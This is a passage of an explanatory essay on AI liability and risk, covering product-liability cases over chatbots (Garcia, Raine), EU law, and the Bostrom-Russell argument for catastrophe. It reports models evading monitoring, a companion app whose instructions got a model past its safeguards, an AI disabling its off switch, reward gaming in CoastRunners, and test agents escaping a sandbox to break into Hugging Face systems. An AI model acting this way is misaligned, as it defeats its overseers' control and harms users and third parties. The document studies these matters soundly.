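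These are good reasons not to use perplexity alone, but Pachocki wrote of limits based on "perplexity and other measurements". 凤凰网科技 reports that Kaplan would add the finished model's overall ability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. Those measures are closer to the dangers that worry both companies, but they are harder to define, and a model that can evade monitoring might be able to hide that ability.

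Altman and Brockman did not say where to set the first limit, who would check that laboratories stayed within it, or what would happen to those that did not. In a post that Mowshowitz quotes, Altman suggested that a discussion of perplexity could help with the safety standards that companies had promised under the White House Accord.

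## Who is liable when a product has no single purpose?

Product liability law determines who pays when a product injures somebody. Under strict liability, which applies in the United States and the EU, a manufacturer can owe compensation for a defective product even if it took reasonable care. Courts usually judge whether a product is defective by starting from what people use it for. That works well for a car but much less well for a chatbot, which people use for homework, tax returns, medical questions and company.

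### A car that steers itself

American courts recognise three kinds of defect. A car has a manufacturing defect if it leaves the factory with a loose brake line, because it doesn't match its own design. It has a design defect if every car of that model carries a danger that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced. A manufacturer may also be liable for failing to warn about a danger that buyers wouldn't recognise. EU law instead applies a single test, whether the product offers the safety that people are entitled to expect.

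A 2019 crash in Florida shows how the tests work. George McGee was driving a Tesla through Key Largo that April with Autopilot, its driver-assistance system, switched on when he dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car ran through a junction where the road ended and hit a parked SUV, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was standing beside it, and badly injuring her boyfriend. Tesla blamed McGee, who had kept his foot on the accelerator. The victims' lawyers replied that Tesla had designed Autopilot for motorways but let drivers switch it on elsewhere, knowing that some would stop watching the road. In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami put a third of the blame on Tesla and ordered it to pay about $243 million, including $200 million in punitive damages. Tesla said it would appeal.

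The jury could judge Autopilot against a definite intended use, which was steering on motorways while the driver paid attention. McGee misused it, but Tesla could foresee that kind of misuse, and a manufacturer has to allow for foreseeable misuse within reason. The jury could also consider an obvious alternative design, software that refuses to switch on where the road is unsuitable, and whether the manual's warning to stay alert was enough.

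### The same tests for a chatbot

Suppose a man photographs a mushroom, asks a general-purpose chatbot whether he can eat it, and ends up in hospital. The developer never sold the chatbot as a guide to mushrooms or for any other particular purpose. The developer can forbid some uses in its terms, but that doesn't establish what the product is for.

Whether the accident was foreseeable depends on how the court describes it. Any developer can foresee that people will ask what is safe to eat, but none could have foreseen this man's photograph. Car makers face the same problem on a smaller scale, because a steering system can be misused in only so many ways. With a chatbot, a court can make almost any harm foreseeable by describing it broadly, or unforeseeable by describing it in detail.

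Design defects are even harder to assess. A nurse who asks for the maximum safe dose of a painkiller needs a direct answer, but the same answer could endanger someone in a crisis. A chatbot that refuses both is safer for the person in crisis and useless to the nurse. Tesla's engineers had to weigh safety against convenience for drivers, while a chatbot's developer has to weigh the safety of one group of users against the needs of people doing entirely different things. A jury comparing alternative chatbot designs has to do the same.

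Warnings also lose much of their value. ChatGPT has long carried a warning that it can make mistakes and that users should check important information. The same warning applies to a poem and a drug dose, so it doesn't help users decide when to worry.

Applying product liability to words was also difficult before chatbots existed. In 1991 a federal appeals court in California heard a suit by two people who had needed liver transplants after relying on *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms*. The court refused to hold the publisher strictly liable because strict liability covered the physical book, not the ideas in it. It distinguished aeronautical charts, which other courts had treated as products, because a pilot uses a chart much as he would use a compass. A chatbot can resemble either the encyclopedia or the chart, depending on the conversation.

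If a start-up rents a model and sells it as a companion for lonely people, an injured user has to work out which company's decisions made the product dangerous. The model may become dangerous only once the start-up has written its instructions, whereas an engineer can test a brake pad before anyone fits it to a car.

### Electronic persons

Before chatbots were common, European politicians worried that robots would learn for themselves and act in ways nobody could have predicted, so that no person would be at fault when one of them hurt someone. In a February 2017 resolution, the European Parliament asked the Commission to consider several remedies, including compulsory insurance and a compensation fund. Another was to give the most sophisticated autonomous robots the status of "electronic persons" in the long run, responsible for making good any damage they caused. The resolution opened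 by mentioning Frankenstein's monster and raised the possibility that AI would eventually surpass human intellect.

The idea had a precedent in companies, which are legal persons without being human and can own money, take out insurance and lose lawsuits.

In April 2018 more than 150 experts in robotics, AI, law and ethics sent the Commission an open letter objecting to the proposal. They wrote that it overrated even the most advanced robots and relied on a view of them "distorted by Science-Fiction". They also argued that no existing legal model fitted. A status modelled on a human being's would give the robot human rights, while one modelled on a company's would still require people to direct the robot.

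An expert group appointed by the Commission also rejected electronic personhood as unnecessary in November 2019, because existing people and organisations could and should be liable for the harm. It pointed out that an electronic person could compensate victims only if it had assets, which would have to come from its maker or owner. If the law then required no further payment from the maker or owner, personhood would mainly protect them from victims' claims.

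The argument about money is stronger than the letter's argument about robots' limited abilities because it would hold even for a machine that matched people at everything. Parliament dropped the idea in October 2020. Its 2017 definition of a smart robot required at least a minor physical body, so ChatGPT would not have qualified.

### What EU law offers a person harmed by a chatbot

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), usually called the Product Liability Directive, replaces a 1985 law that left it unclear whether software was a product. Under the new directive, software is a product even if a company gives it away.

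The new rules cover products that companies place on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. The Council of the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2025) changed this date from 9 December. Without the correction, neither law would have covered a product launched on 9 December, because the 1985 law covers only products launched before that day. Older products stay under the old law unless a later substantial modification or update brings them under the new one (Product Law Perspective, 2026). Developers often replace the model behind a chatbot within a year, so this exception could soon cover most of the chatbots people use.

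A user might become seriously ill after months of conversations in which a chatbot encouraged her delusions. The directive covers medically recognised damage to psychological health. She would have to prove that the chatbot was defective and that the defect caused her illness, but not that the developer was careless. The court has to consider how people could reasonably be expected to use the product, so the developer can't win simply by saying that it never meant the chatbot for therapy. The developer also can't exclude its liability in its terms of use.

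She would also get help with evidence. If her claim is plausible, the court can order the developer to disclose relevant material, which might include its safety tests. If the developer refuses, the court presumes a defect. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, she needs to show only that a defect, or its link to her illness, is likely. The developer can try to rebut these presumptions. It can also escape liability by proving that the state of scientific knowledge made the defect impossible to discover.

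If a start-up builds a chatbot on another company's model, a person it harms may be able to claim against both companies, because the maker of a defective component is liable too. The model's developer has a defence if it can prove that the defect came from the start-up's design or instructions.

The directive doesn't help a job applicant whom a chatbot unfairly ranked last. It covers death, injury, and damage to private property and data, but not discrimination or a lost salary. The AI Liability Directive, which the Commission proposed in September 2022, might have helped by making it easier to sue over AI under national rules on fault. In February 2025 the Commission said it saw no prospect of agreement and would withdraw the proposal, which it did later that year.

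| | Product Liability Directive | AI Liability Directive (withdrawn) |
|---|---|---|
| What the injured person must prove | A defect, damage and the link between them | Somebody's fault, damage and the link between them |
| Harm covered | Death, injury, private property and data | Whatever national law compensates, including discrimination |
| Disclosure of evidence | For any product, if the claim is plausible | Only for high-risk AI systems |
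| Presumed link to the harm | If the defect typically causes such harm, or if proof is excessively difficult and a link is likely | Between the fault and the AI's output; for AI that is not high-risk, only if proof is excessively difficult |

The withdrawal therefore makes very little difference to the user with delusions. An ordinary chatbot is not high-risk under the AI Act, so the second directive would have given her no right to evidence, and she would have had to prove fault. The job applicant loses more, because hiring is a high-risk use and the directive would have let the applicant ask a court for the technical records behind the ranking.

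### Garcia and the line between design and ideas

The United States has no equivalent federal law on AI, so its judges are applying older state rules. The first important ruling concerned Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old from Florida who died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversations on Character.AI, an app that lets users talk to invented characters. He had become attached to one based on *Game of Thrones*. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company behind the app, its founders and Google.

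She alleged that the app didn't check users' ages, gave them no way to exclude indecent content and made characters seem human. Some stuttered or typed "Uhm", and many insisted they were real people. She also said nobody had warned her. The company answered that Character.AI was a service, not a product, and that the First Amendment, which protects free speech, gave users a right to receive what the characters said.

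On 21 May 2025, Judge Anne Conway of the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida let most of *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025) go ahead. She treated the app as a product where the claims arose from its design, but not where they arose from "ideas or expressions within the app". She was not prepared to hold, at that stage, that a language model's output is speech. She also found that the company owed users a duty of care, since it had released something with a foreseeable risk that it was in a position to control. She assumed throughout that Garcia's allegations were true, as a judge must at that point in a case.

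Conway's distinction between design and ideas makes sense for age checks, which have nothing to do with what a character says. It is less clear for the stutter, because an "Uhm" is both a design choice and part of the text, and the same training produces the mannerisms and the message. A company could argue that nearly everything a chatbot does is expression, while a claimant could argue that nearly all of it is design.

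The ruling on Google matters more for companies that supply general-purpose models. Garcia alleged that engineers had first built the underlying model at Google, and that Google had contributed technology and the specialised computing the app needed. Conway wrote that Google would not be a supplier merely because the app used technology similar to what Google had made public. But Google's alleged contribution went beyond that, so Conway let Garcia proceed with the claim that Google had made a defective component and helped to integrate it.

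*What the Megan Garcia case tells us about AI Liability*, from AI Laws, takes the decision as a sign that existing law is flexible enough for AI. *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, on Eric Goldman's blog, warns that early victories like this one may give families false hope. The case did not resolve the disagreement. Garcia, Character.AI and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle on undisclosed terms, so there was no trial and no appeal court reviewed Conway's reasoning.

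### Raine and the cases against ChatGPT

Character.AI was sold mainly as entertainment, but *Raine v. OpenAI* concerns ChatGPT. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, first used it for schoolwork and later talked to it about suicide. He died in April 2025. His parents sued that August for wrongful death, negligence and strict product liability, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged him and given him practical information.

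The family also pointed to an alternative design. According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025), they alleged that OpenAI already had technology that blocked requests for copyrighted material and chose not to use it for conversations about self-harm. Like the comparison the Tesla lawyers made, this one is concrete, since a jury could ask why a company would stop one kind of conversation and let the other continue.

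OpenAI denied that ChatGPT caused Adam Raine's death. It blamed, among other things, his "misuse" and "unforeseeable use" of the product, and argued that he had broken its terms of service, as TechSpot reported. It also said that ChatGPT had directed him to crisis services and trusted people more than 100 times, according to MLex's *OpenAI answers US chatbot safety complaint from family of Adam Raine* (2025). If the system responded to signs of danger that often, it is hard to argue that such use was unforeseeable, though the warnings may still persuade a jury that OpenAI took reasonable precautions.

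In February 2026 Judge Stephen Murphy joined the Raines' case to eleven others in the Superior Court of California's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). OpenAI supported the move and the Raines opposed it. Murphy paused all twelve cases until another judge took charge. More families have sued since. On 1 December 2026 KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* (2026) described the families as still learning whether the law can hold OpenAI responsible.

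The topic of a conversation may reveal little about its risks. In one of the newer cases, Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon, had talked to ChatGPT about eudaimonia, the ancient Greek idea of a flourishing life. His father told KQED that the conversations led Mathias to believe that a person of his character was bound to suffer. A developer listing dangerous uses in advance would probably not have included Greek philosophy.

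Lawyers for several of the families have avoided this problem by challenging features that ChatGPT has however it is used. In asking the court to join the cases, they objected to its memory for personal details, its human manner, and its tendency to agree with the user and prolong the conversation. If a jury accepts that these features are defects, it won't have to decide what ChatGPT is for.

### The states sue over promises

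On 14 October 2026, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own state's courts, mainly under consumer protection law. The states mainly accuse OpenAI of making unfounded claims that its products were safe, especially for children (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). They cite suicides, violence, delusions, dangerous medical advice and poor tax advice. They also object to ChatGPT's agreeable, human manner and to the collection of children's data.

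Generality is a problem for OpenAI under this approach because it sold one product for almost everything and called it safe, so the states can use a failure in any area as evidence against that promise. They don't have to establish an intended purpose, and a deception claim depends less on whether software counts as a product. But they have to show that OpenAI's statements were misleading, and a company that promises less is harder to sue for deception even if its chatbot is just as dangerous.

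OpenAI replied that it has built protections for children, including safeguards against content about self-harm and violence (Levy, 2026, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*). It also said that ChatGPT is meant for people aged 13 and over, that those under 18 need a parent's permission, and that it wants policies for the whole industry.

The states want penalties, damages and court orders requiring changes to ChatGPT. Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026) reports that some also want to restrict the development of self-improving models unless OpenAI can show that they are aligned with human values. Iowa added a separate claim about OpenAI's tests of autonomous agents. That goes well beyond what consumers were told about a chatbot, and a state judge may be reluctant to supervise AI research.

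The suits are at an early stage, and no court has tried the claims. Florida had brought a similar suit in June, and California followed in November with one that calls OpenAI a public nuisance, according to Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026).

### AlienChat

A Chinese court has dealt with how to divide blame between the makers of a model and the makers of an app built on it. In September 2025, a district court in Shanghai convicted two developers of AlienChat, a companion app, of producing obscene material for profit. It sentenced one to four years in prison and the other to 18 months. They appealed, and a higher court heard the case in January 2026.

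The system's developers had not trained the underlying language model, but they had written instructions that got it past its usual restrictions. Sun and colleagues report that the court blamed them, not the model's developer, because components outside the model had led it to produce the sexual content.

That seems right on these facts, and the EU's new directive would support the same result in a claim for damages, since a component maker is not liable for a fault in somebody else's design. But this was a criminal case about people who deliberately removed a safeguard, so it doesn't settle who should pay if an app developer writes harmless instructions and the model gives dangerous advice anyway.

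### Are models like electric motors?

Andrew Ng gave the best-known argument against holding the makers of AI models liable for harmful uses of them. He made it in June 2024, when he objected to SB 1047, a California AI safety bill that Governor Newsom later vetoed. Ng compared models to electric motors, which can go into a blender, a dialysis machine or a guided bomb. He argued that if motor manufacturers were liable for every harmful use, they would have to close or make motors too small to be useful. He concluded that safety is a property of applications, not of the technology inside them.

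Liability law already reflects much of this. A company that supplies a motor with no defects normally owes nothing if a customer puts it in a badly designed blender. The company must pay if the motor is faulty and catches fire, or if the company helped design the blender. The analogy therefore supports protecting a model's developer only if the model has no defects and someone else made the decisions that caused the harm, which describes AlienChat fairly well.

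ChatGPT differs from a component such as a motor because OpenAI supplies the finished product as well as the model. OpenAI also runs ChatGPT on its own servers, so it can analyse conversations as they happen and change the system overnight. A motor manufacturer can't tell whether its motor is turning a blender or guiding a bomb, and can't change the motor once it has left the factory.

Detection is imperfect, but it can still be worthwhile. Suppose that in a million conversations mentioning overdoses, 1,000 users are in danger. A safeguard recognises 90 percent of them and wrongly reacts to 2 percent of everybody else:

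0.9 × 1,000 = 900 people in danger recognised

0.02 × 999,000 = 19,980 false alarms

The safeguard raises about 22 false alarms for every person it recognises. If it blocks the answer, many nurses and students will be annoyed, and a few may be worse off. If it only adds a crisis number and a careful question, a false alarm wastes a few seconds. American judges often ask whether the burden of a precaution would have been smaller than the harm it was likely to prevent. Adding the number and the question would pass that test even if it helped only a few of the 900.

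The reply to Ng is weaker when one user plans to harm somebody else and hides it. A woman has sued OpenAI over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, alleging that ChatGPT encouraged the gunman. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that OpenAI has asked a federal court to dismiss the suit, arguing that it could not have known what he planned and had no duty to warn in a way that could have prevented the attack. OpenAI is closer to the motor manufacturer if his questions were ones that thousands of harmless people also ask, but not if he described his plan.

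The analogy suits models that anyone can download better than it suits ChatGPT. Once a developer has published a model's parameters, it can't read the conversations, add a crisis number or recall the copies. It can still test the model beforehand and train it to refuse some requests, though users can often undo that training. A rule based purely on continuing control would therefore favour developers that give up control, even when their models are more dangerous. The EU's directive limits this advantage by exempting free and open-source software only if it is developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. A company that publishes a model as part of its business can still be liable for defects that existed when it released the model.

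## Does serious danger require general AI?

Lawsuits can compensate people after an accident, but they are little help against a disaster that kills thousands or that nobody can undo. The researchers who reassured the public in 2016 mostly assumed that only general AI could cause such a disaster. They were partly right, because a machine has to know about much more than one task to escape human control through its own planning. But a narrow system can also do great damage if people supply the plan, or if it acts faster than anyone can respond.

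### The argument from generality to catastrophe

Nick Bostrom and Stuart Russell, who opposed Oren Etzioni in the 2016 dispute, made the best-known case that general AI could be catastrophic. The danger Bostrom described in his 2014 book was superintelligence, by which he meant far outdoing people in nearly every field, according to the online *Superintelligence Reading Group*.

The argument starts with badly stated objectives. Russell (2019), in *Human Compatible*, compares the problem to King Midas, who asked that everything he touched turn to gold and found that this included his food and his family. People can't list everything they care about, so a machine that pursues a stated objective very effectively may sacrifice whatever they left out. Russell imagines a superintelligent system that is asked to cure cancer as quickly as possible and gives everyone tumours, because that is the fastest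 way to test millions of compounds.

A driving program can have a badly stated objective too. If its passenger asks to reach the airport as fast as possible, it might drive at 180 miles an hour. Russell thinks engineers can manage this kind of mistake, because one car has only local effects and they can find most faults in simulators and on test drives. There is no equivalent way to test the release of a system that affects the whole world.

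A more capable system can also find methods its designers never considered. Bostrom (2014), in *Superintelligence*, gives the example of a machine whose goal is to make its sponsor happy. At first it can do this only by giving helpful answers and earning money. Later it becomes clever enough to realise that electrodes in the sponsor's brain would work better. Bostrom warns that "when dumb, smarter is safer; yet when smart, smarter is more dangerous." By the time such a machine exists, engineers might have spent decades watching cars and drones become safer as they became smarter, and they would expect the trend to continue.

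Russell argues that a sufficiently intelligent machine told to fetch coffee has a reason to disable its off switch, even if it has no survival instinct, because it can't fetch the coffee once somebody has switched it off. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, calls this instrumental convergence, meaning that some intermediate goals, such as survival, are useful for almost any final goal. He also argues that greater intelligence need not bring better goals. Russell makes the same point in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*, where he notes that a better driving program doesn't start refusing to visit addresses that are divisible by 17.

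Finally, the machine might set off the runaway self-improvement that the White House considered possible in 2016. The mathematician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that a machine better than people at every intellectual activity would also be better at designing machines. Russell considers runaway self-improvement plausible but not certain, because each improvement might be harder than the last.

Being far better than people at one task is not enough to make a machine dangerous in the way Bostrom and Russell describe. A chess engine pursues its objective better than any person, but it seems safe because it can only make chess moves and has no information about the switch that turns it off. Bostrom even counts calculators as narrow superintelligences, according to *Superintelligence 15*, a guide to one chapter of his book.

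### Which steps depend on breadth

The steps of the argument make quite different demands on a machine:

| Step | What the machine needs |
|---|---|
| Pursuing a badly stated objective | An objective and some way to act on it |
| Finding unforeseen methods | Skill at searching for solutions, plus breadth if the method lies outside the task |
| Resisting correction | Knowledge of who could stop it and how, unless a programmer supplies the defence |
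| Improving itself | Great skill at AI research |
| Overpowering people | Autonomy and great skill in a few decisive fields, such as hacking or persuasion |

Narrow programs already find ways to do their tasks that their designers didn't expect. In 2016 OpenAI trained one to play *CoastRunners*, a boat-racing game, and rewarded it for points. The program learned to skip the race and circle a lagoon, hitting the same three targets each time they reappeared. Its boat caught fire and crashed into others, but it scored on average about 20 percent more than human players. However, the program could affect only the game.

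Resisting correction appears to require more breadth, though a programmer can build in a crude form of resistance. In 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a self-copying program onto the internet. It usually left a computer alone if another copy was already running there. Morris realised that administrators could protect their machines by faking the presence of a copy, so he made the program copy itself anyway one time in seven. The copies piled up and brought thousands of computers to a near standstill. The program could defend itself only against the countermeasure Morris had anticipated, whereas a machine with broad knowledge might work out new defences.

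Whether it would want to is less clear. The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow used decision theory to study an agent with randomly chosen desires. He found that it would tend to preserve those desires, leave less to chance and keep its options open, but found no general tendency to seek survival or resources. Critics reply that his models leave out the actions that matter, such as gaining power now to use later. Keeping options open also favours survival in many situations, since a machine that has been switched off has no options. Gallow's result still weakens the claim that catastrophe is the default outcome.

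Good's argument about self-improvement depends on only one of the many abilities in his definition, designing machines, so it could apply to a system that is excellent at AI research but very poor at law or cooking. Such a system would still be much broader than a chess engine, because it would have to read papers, write software, plan experiments and judge the results.

The same goes for overpowering people. *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, a university handout, lists as a separate premise that the machine could take control of any resource on Earth. Russell points out that chimpanzees probably have better short-term memories than we do, yet they survive only because we allow it. A machine could likewise be worse than people at some tasks and still overpower them. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) goes further and argues that AI could threaten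 human survival without being human-level, general or superintelligent.

Bostrom and Russell's argument requires some breadth of ability, but how much depends on the machine's goal and on who is trying to stop it. We could not tell from a system's score on an AGI test whether it had enough breadth for the argument to apply.

### Four kinds of system

Autonomy, the degree to which a system pursues a goal over many steps without human direction, is separate from breadth. A system can have either, both or neither, and systems of each kind have caused harm.

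Biological design models are narrow and have no autonomy. They propose proteins or stretches of DNA with chosen properties, and a person decides what to do with the proposals. In September 2025, scientists at the Arc Institute and Stanford reported using such models to design complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria, and 16 of the designs worked in the laboratory. As a precaution, they had kept viruses that infect people, animals and plants out of the training data. The following month, a team led by Microsoft reported that some of the software that DNA suppliers use to check orders had missed AI-redesigned versions of dangerous proteins. The team worked only on computers and helped to fix the software before publishing.

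These results are good evidence that biological design models can produce working designs and that existing safeguards have had gaps. They are much weaker evidence that an attack is likely, because an attacker would also need materials, equipment and considerable skill, and there is no publicly known attack using such a model. But the danger doesn't depend on the model having goals or knowing anything beyond biology, since the attacker would supply the goals and the other knowledge. President Biden's order set a lower compute threshold for biological models, and Governor Newsom mentioned smaller, specialised models when he vetoed SB 1047.

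Trading programs are narrow but autonomous, and they were involved in the flash crash of 6 May 2010. Two US regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, later reconstructed the crash from trading records. A mutual fund company used a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts tied to the US stock market, worth about $4.1 billion. The program was set to sell 9 percent of the number of contracts traded in the previous minute, regardless of price.

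That instruction was safe only while heavy trading meant plenty of real buyers. As the price fell, high-speed programs bought contracts and quickly resold them to one another. In one 14-second period they traded more than 27,000 contracts but kept only about 200. The selling program responded to the extra trading by selling faster. If trading rose from 50,000 contracts a minute to 100,000, for example, the program's sales target rose from 4,500 to 9,000, even if nobody new wanted to buy.

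The Dow Jones index fell by nearly 1,000 points, about 9 percent, and recovered most of the loss within minutes. An automatic five-second pause in futures trading halted the slide before people could agree on what was happening. Some shares briefly traded for a cent, and the exchanges cancelled more than 20,000 trades.

There is strong evidence that the programs behaved in a way nobody wanted, but their share of the blame is still disputed. The exchange that handled the futures argued that the fund company's sales were too small to explain the fall, and a London trader, Navinder Sarao, later admitted placing orders he meant to cancel. The crash wasn't a catastrophe, but it shows that people can lose control of programs just because the programs are too fast, which Bostrom and Russell's argument doesn't cover. None of these programs resisted correction, and they were simple enough that many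 people wouldn't call them AI.

Russell's example of a dangerous narrow system is the software that chooses posts on social media. He argues that programs rewarded for clicks learn to make users more predictable, often by making their politics more extreme, and he connects this with the resurgence of fascism. The evidence doesn't support a claim that large. In experiments around the 2020 US election, researchers working with Meta switched thousands of users to chronological feeds for three months and found no significant change in political polarisation. A ten-day experiment on X, published in 2025, did find that people who saw fewer hostile partisan posts felt slightly warmer towards the other party. Neither experiment could measure the effects of years of use on a whole country.

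A chatbot that only answers questions is general-purpose but has little autonomy. The worst harms that people attribute to chatbots are individual deaths, including those of Sewell Setzer and Adam Raine. The evidence consists largely of conversation logs and the families' allegations, and companies dispute the cause. Even a rare problem would affect many people, however. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.15 percent of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. With 800 million weekly users, that comes to

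0.0015 × 800 million = 1.2 million people a week

This figure counts people in distress, not people harmed by ChatGPT, and the conversations may have helped some of them.

Developers also worry that a chatbot could guide somebody through making a weapon. In May 2025 Anthropic introduced stricter safeguards with Claude Opus 4 because it could no longer rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic technical training do this. That uncertainty is a reason for caution but doesn't prove that the model could provide such help. The chatbot's breadth matters more here than its autonomy, because the person does the work and the chatbot fills gaps in their knowledge of several fields.

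AI agents combine breadth with autonomy. In July 2026, OpenAI models being tested escaped an isolated environment and broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI acknowledged this in a technical report and described it as an unintended result of the models' attempts to solve the test. That account closely matches what Bostrom and Russell predicted about badly stated objectives and unforeseen methods. Because the admission goes against the company's interest, it is stronger evidence than a thought experiment or a lawsuit.

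The break-in does not establish the rest of their argument. It happened during a test, after OpenAI had turned off some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities, and it fell far short of overpowering humanity. But the agents did serious things that nobody had asked for, even though they were far from superintelligent in Bostrom's sense. It is therefore too late to start worrying about control only when a machine matches people at everything.

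### Present harms and future catastrophes

Researchers still divided much of their work along the old distinction. Those who studied bias, privacy and accidents worked mostly on narrow systems already in use, while those who studied human extinction worked on general systems that didn't yet exist. Baum (2018) called the two groups "presentists" and "futurists" in *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence*. Some presentists thought the futurists were wasting attention on fantasies, and some futurists thought extinction mattered far more than any harm AI was doing at the time.

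Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2019), in *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI*, called the division a mistake. They argued that policies and collaborations set up for current problems could affect how society copes with much more powerful systems. People working on current problems could in turn use the forecasts and contingency plans of those concerned with more powerful systems.

Amazon wanted its CV screener to find good engineers, but trained it to reproduce old hiring decisions. Russell's imaginary cancer machine also pursues a poor substitute for what people want. Engineers who learn to detect this mismatch in a CV screener won't automatically be able to detect it in a superintelligent system, but they will be working on a version of the same problem.

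Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, showed that the labels "near-term" and "long-term" mixed up four questions: how advanced the AI is, how soon its effects appear, how certain they are, and how extreme they are. Each is a matter of degree, and the answer to one doesn't determine the others. For example, a simple CV screener that keeps people from poor districts out of work could increase inequality for generations. Researchers who sorted themselves into near-term and long-term groups could easily neglect this long-term effect of a current system.

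The labels also obscured what Etzioni and Bostrom disagreed about. Bostrom had never claimed that superintelligence was near. Prunkl and Whittlestone thought he and Etzioni really disagreed about whether the problem was important and whether anyone could usefully work on it yet.

*Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that AI short of AGI could make other dangers worse, for instance by changing the balance of power between countries or the information people rely on in a crisis. This possibility has been somewhat neglected, and many extinction scenarios assume that somebody builds AGI. The argument is plausible but hard to test, because AI would be only one of many causes.

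Better labels don't settle every dispute. Someone who believes we should help the worst-off people alive today may still work on biased hiring, and someone who expects AI to improve very quickly may still work on preventing extinction. Baum proposed instead dividing people into those who develop AI for its intellectual interest and those who want it to benefit society, which would put many presentists and futurists on the same side.

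### Does talk of extinction distract people?

The sharpest accusation between the two groups is that warnings about extinction take attention away from people whom AI is already harming. Kate Crawford made it in 2016, when most AI was narrow. In 2023, after ChatGPT's release, a *Nature* editorial urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday". *Big bang, low bar*, a reply to the editorial, quotes its conclusion that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive".

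The claim that talk of extinction distracts people from current harm assumes that attention is limited and that such talk is what uses it up. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) questions the second assumption. Critics say that such talk attracts investment by making AI seem more powerful, but the paper offers a simpler explanation, that ChatGPT attracted the investment and the rapid progress then made people worry. The paper does accept that some talk of extinction could distract people, especially if the speaker discusses only imaginary future systems and plays down current harm.

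*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments that tested whether warnings about existential risk distract the public from AI's immediate harms. The experiments ran between February and June 2024 and had 10,800 participants in total. The first had 3,000 Americans, the second had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third had 4,800 Americans. The samples were balanced by gender and political ideology.

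Hoes and Gilardi randomly assigned the participants in each experiment to four groups. One group read five headlines with short introductions about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Another read about immediate harms, and a third about benefits. The control group read nothing. The researchers used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*, so that differences in tone would not affect the answers.

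Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. In the second and third experiments they also rated how likely the outcomes were within ten years, and how much impact they would have. Reading about existential risk did make people think AI more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. If it also distracted them, their ratings of immediate harms should have fallen. The table shows how those ratings differed from the control group's:

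| Rating of immediate harms | Earlier experiment | Third experiment |
|---|---|---|
| AI's capability of causing them (1 to 5) | +0.18 | +0.12 |
| Likelihood (1 to 10) | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact if they happen (1 to 10) | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Five of the six differences are increases. The exception is a fall of 0.42 in the second experiment, which is what the critics would predict. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and even if none were true, about three or four would pass a 5 percent significance test by chance. After a correction for the number of hypotheses, only the rise of 0.18 was significant, though the fall only just missed the usual standard. The second experiment on its own would have left the question open, but the fall did not recur in the larger third experiment, so it may well have been chance.

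In every group of the third experiment, participants also thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to cause them. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested campaign messages on 1,063 people and similarly found that concern about AI rose when the messages dealt with jobs, relationships and mental health. They were looking for ways to mobilise the public and concluded that warnings of extinction had not kept people mobilised for long.

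Hoes and Gilardi's results are good evidence against a simple version of the accusation, that reading about extinction makes people care less about bias or lost jobs. But their participants read five headlines and answered questions soon afterwards, which is very different from years of news coverage. A rating scale also lets people call every problem serious, whereas a newspaper editor has to choose what goes on the front page, and a foundation can't spend the same money on both preventing extinction and auditing CV screeners.

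*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) therefore treats it as an open question whether such talk affects funding, regulation and the choice of experts. Some organisations have tried to avoid choosing between current and long-term risks. AlgorithmWatch, which campaigns mainly on the current effects of AI, wrote in 2025 that it takes long-term risks seriously but objects when AGI receives outsized attention, because highly capable models already need governing. California's legislators evidently had time for both that year, when they passed SB 53, on catastrophic risks, and SB 243, on companion chatbots, in the same session. However, a legislature can pass another bill more easily than a foundation can find more money.

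## Could policy keep AI narrow?

For decades "narrow" described the only AI anyone could build. Since 2019 some researchers have treated narrowness as a goal. They want very capable AI tools without machines that could replace people at everything, but they disagree about what to restrict. One would limit the task each system performs, another would limit its mix of abilities and the computing power behind it, and a third would limit its freedom to act.

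### Many services instead of one agent

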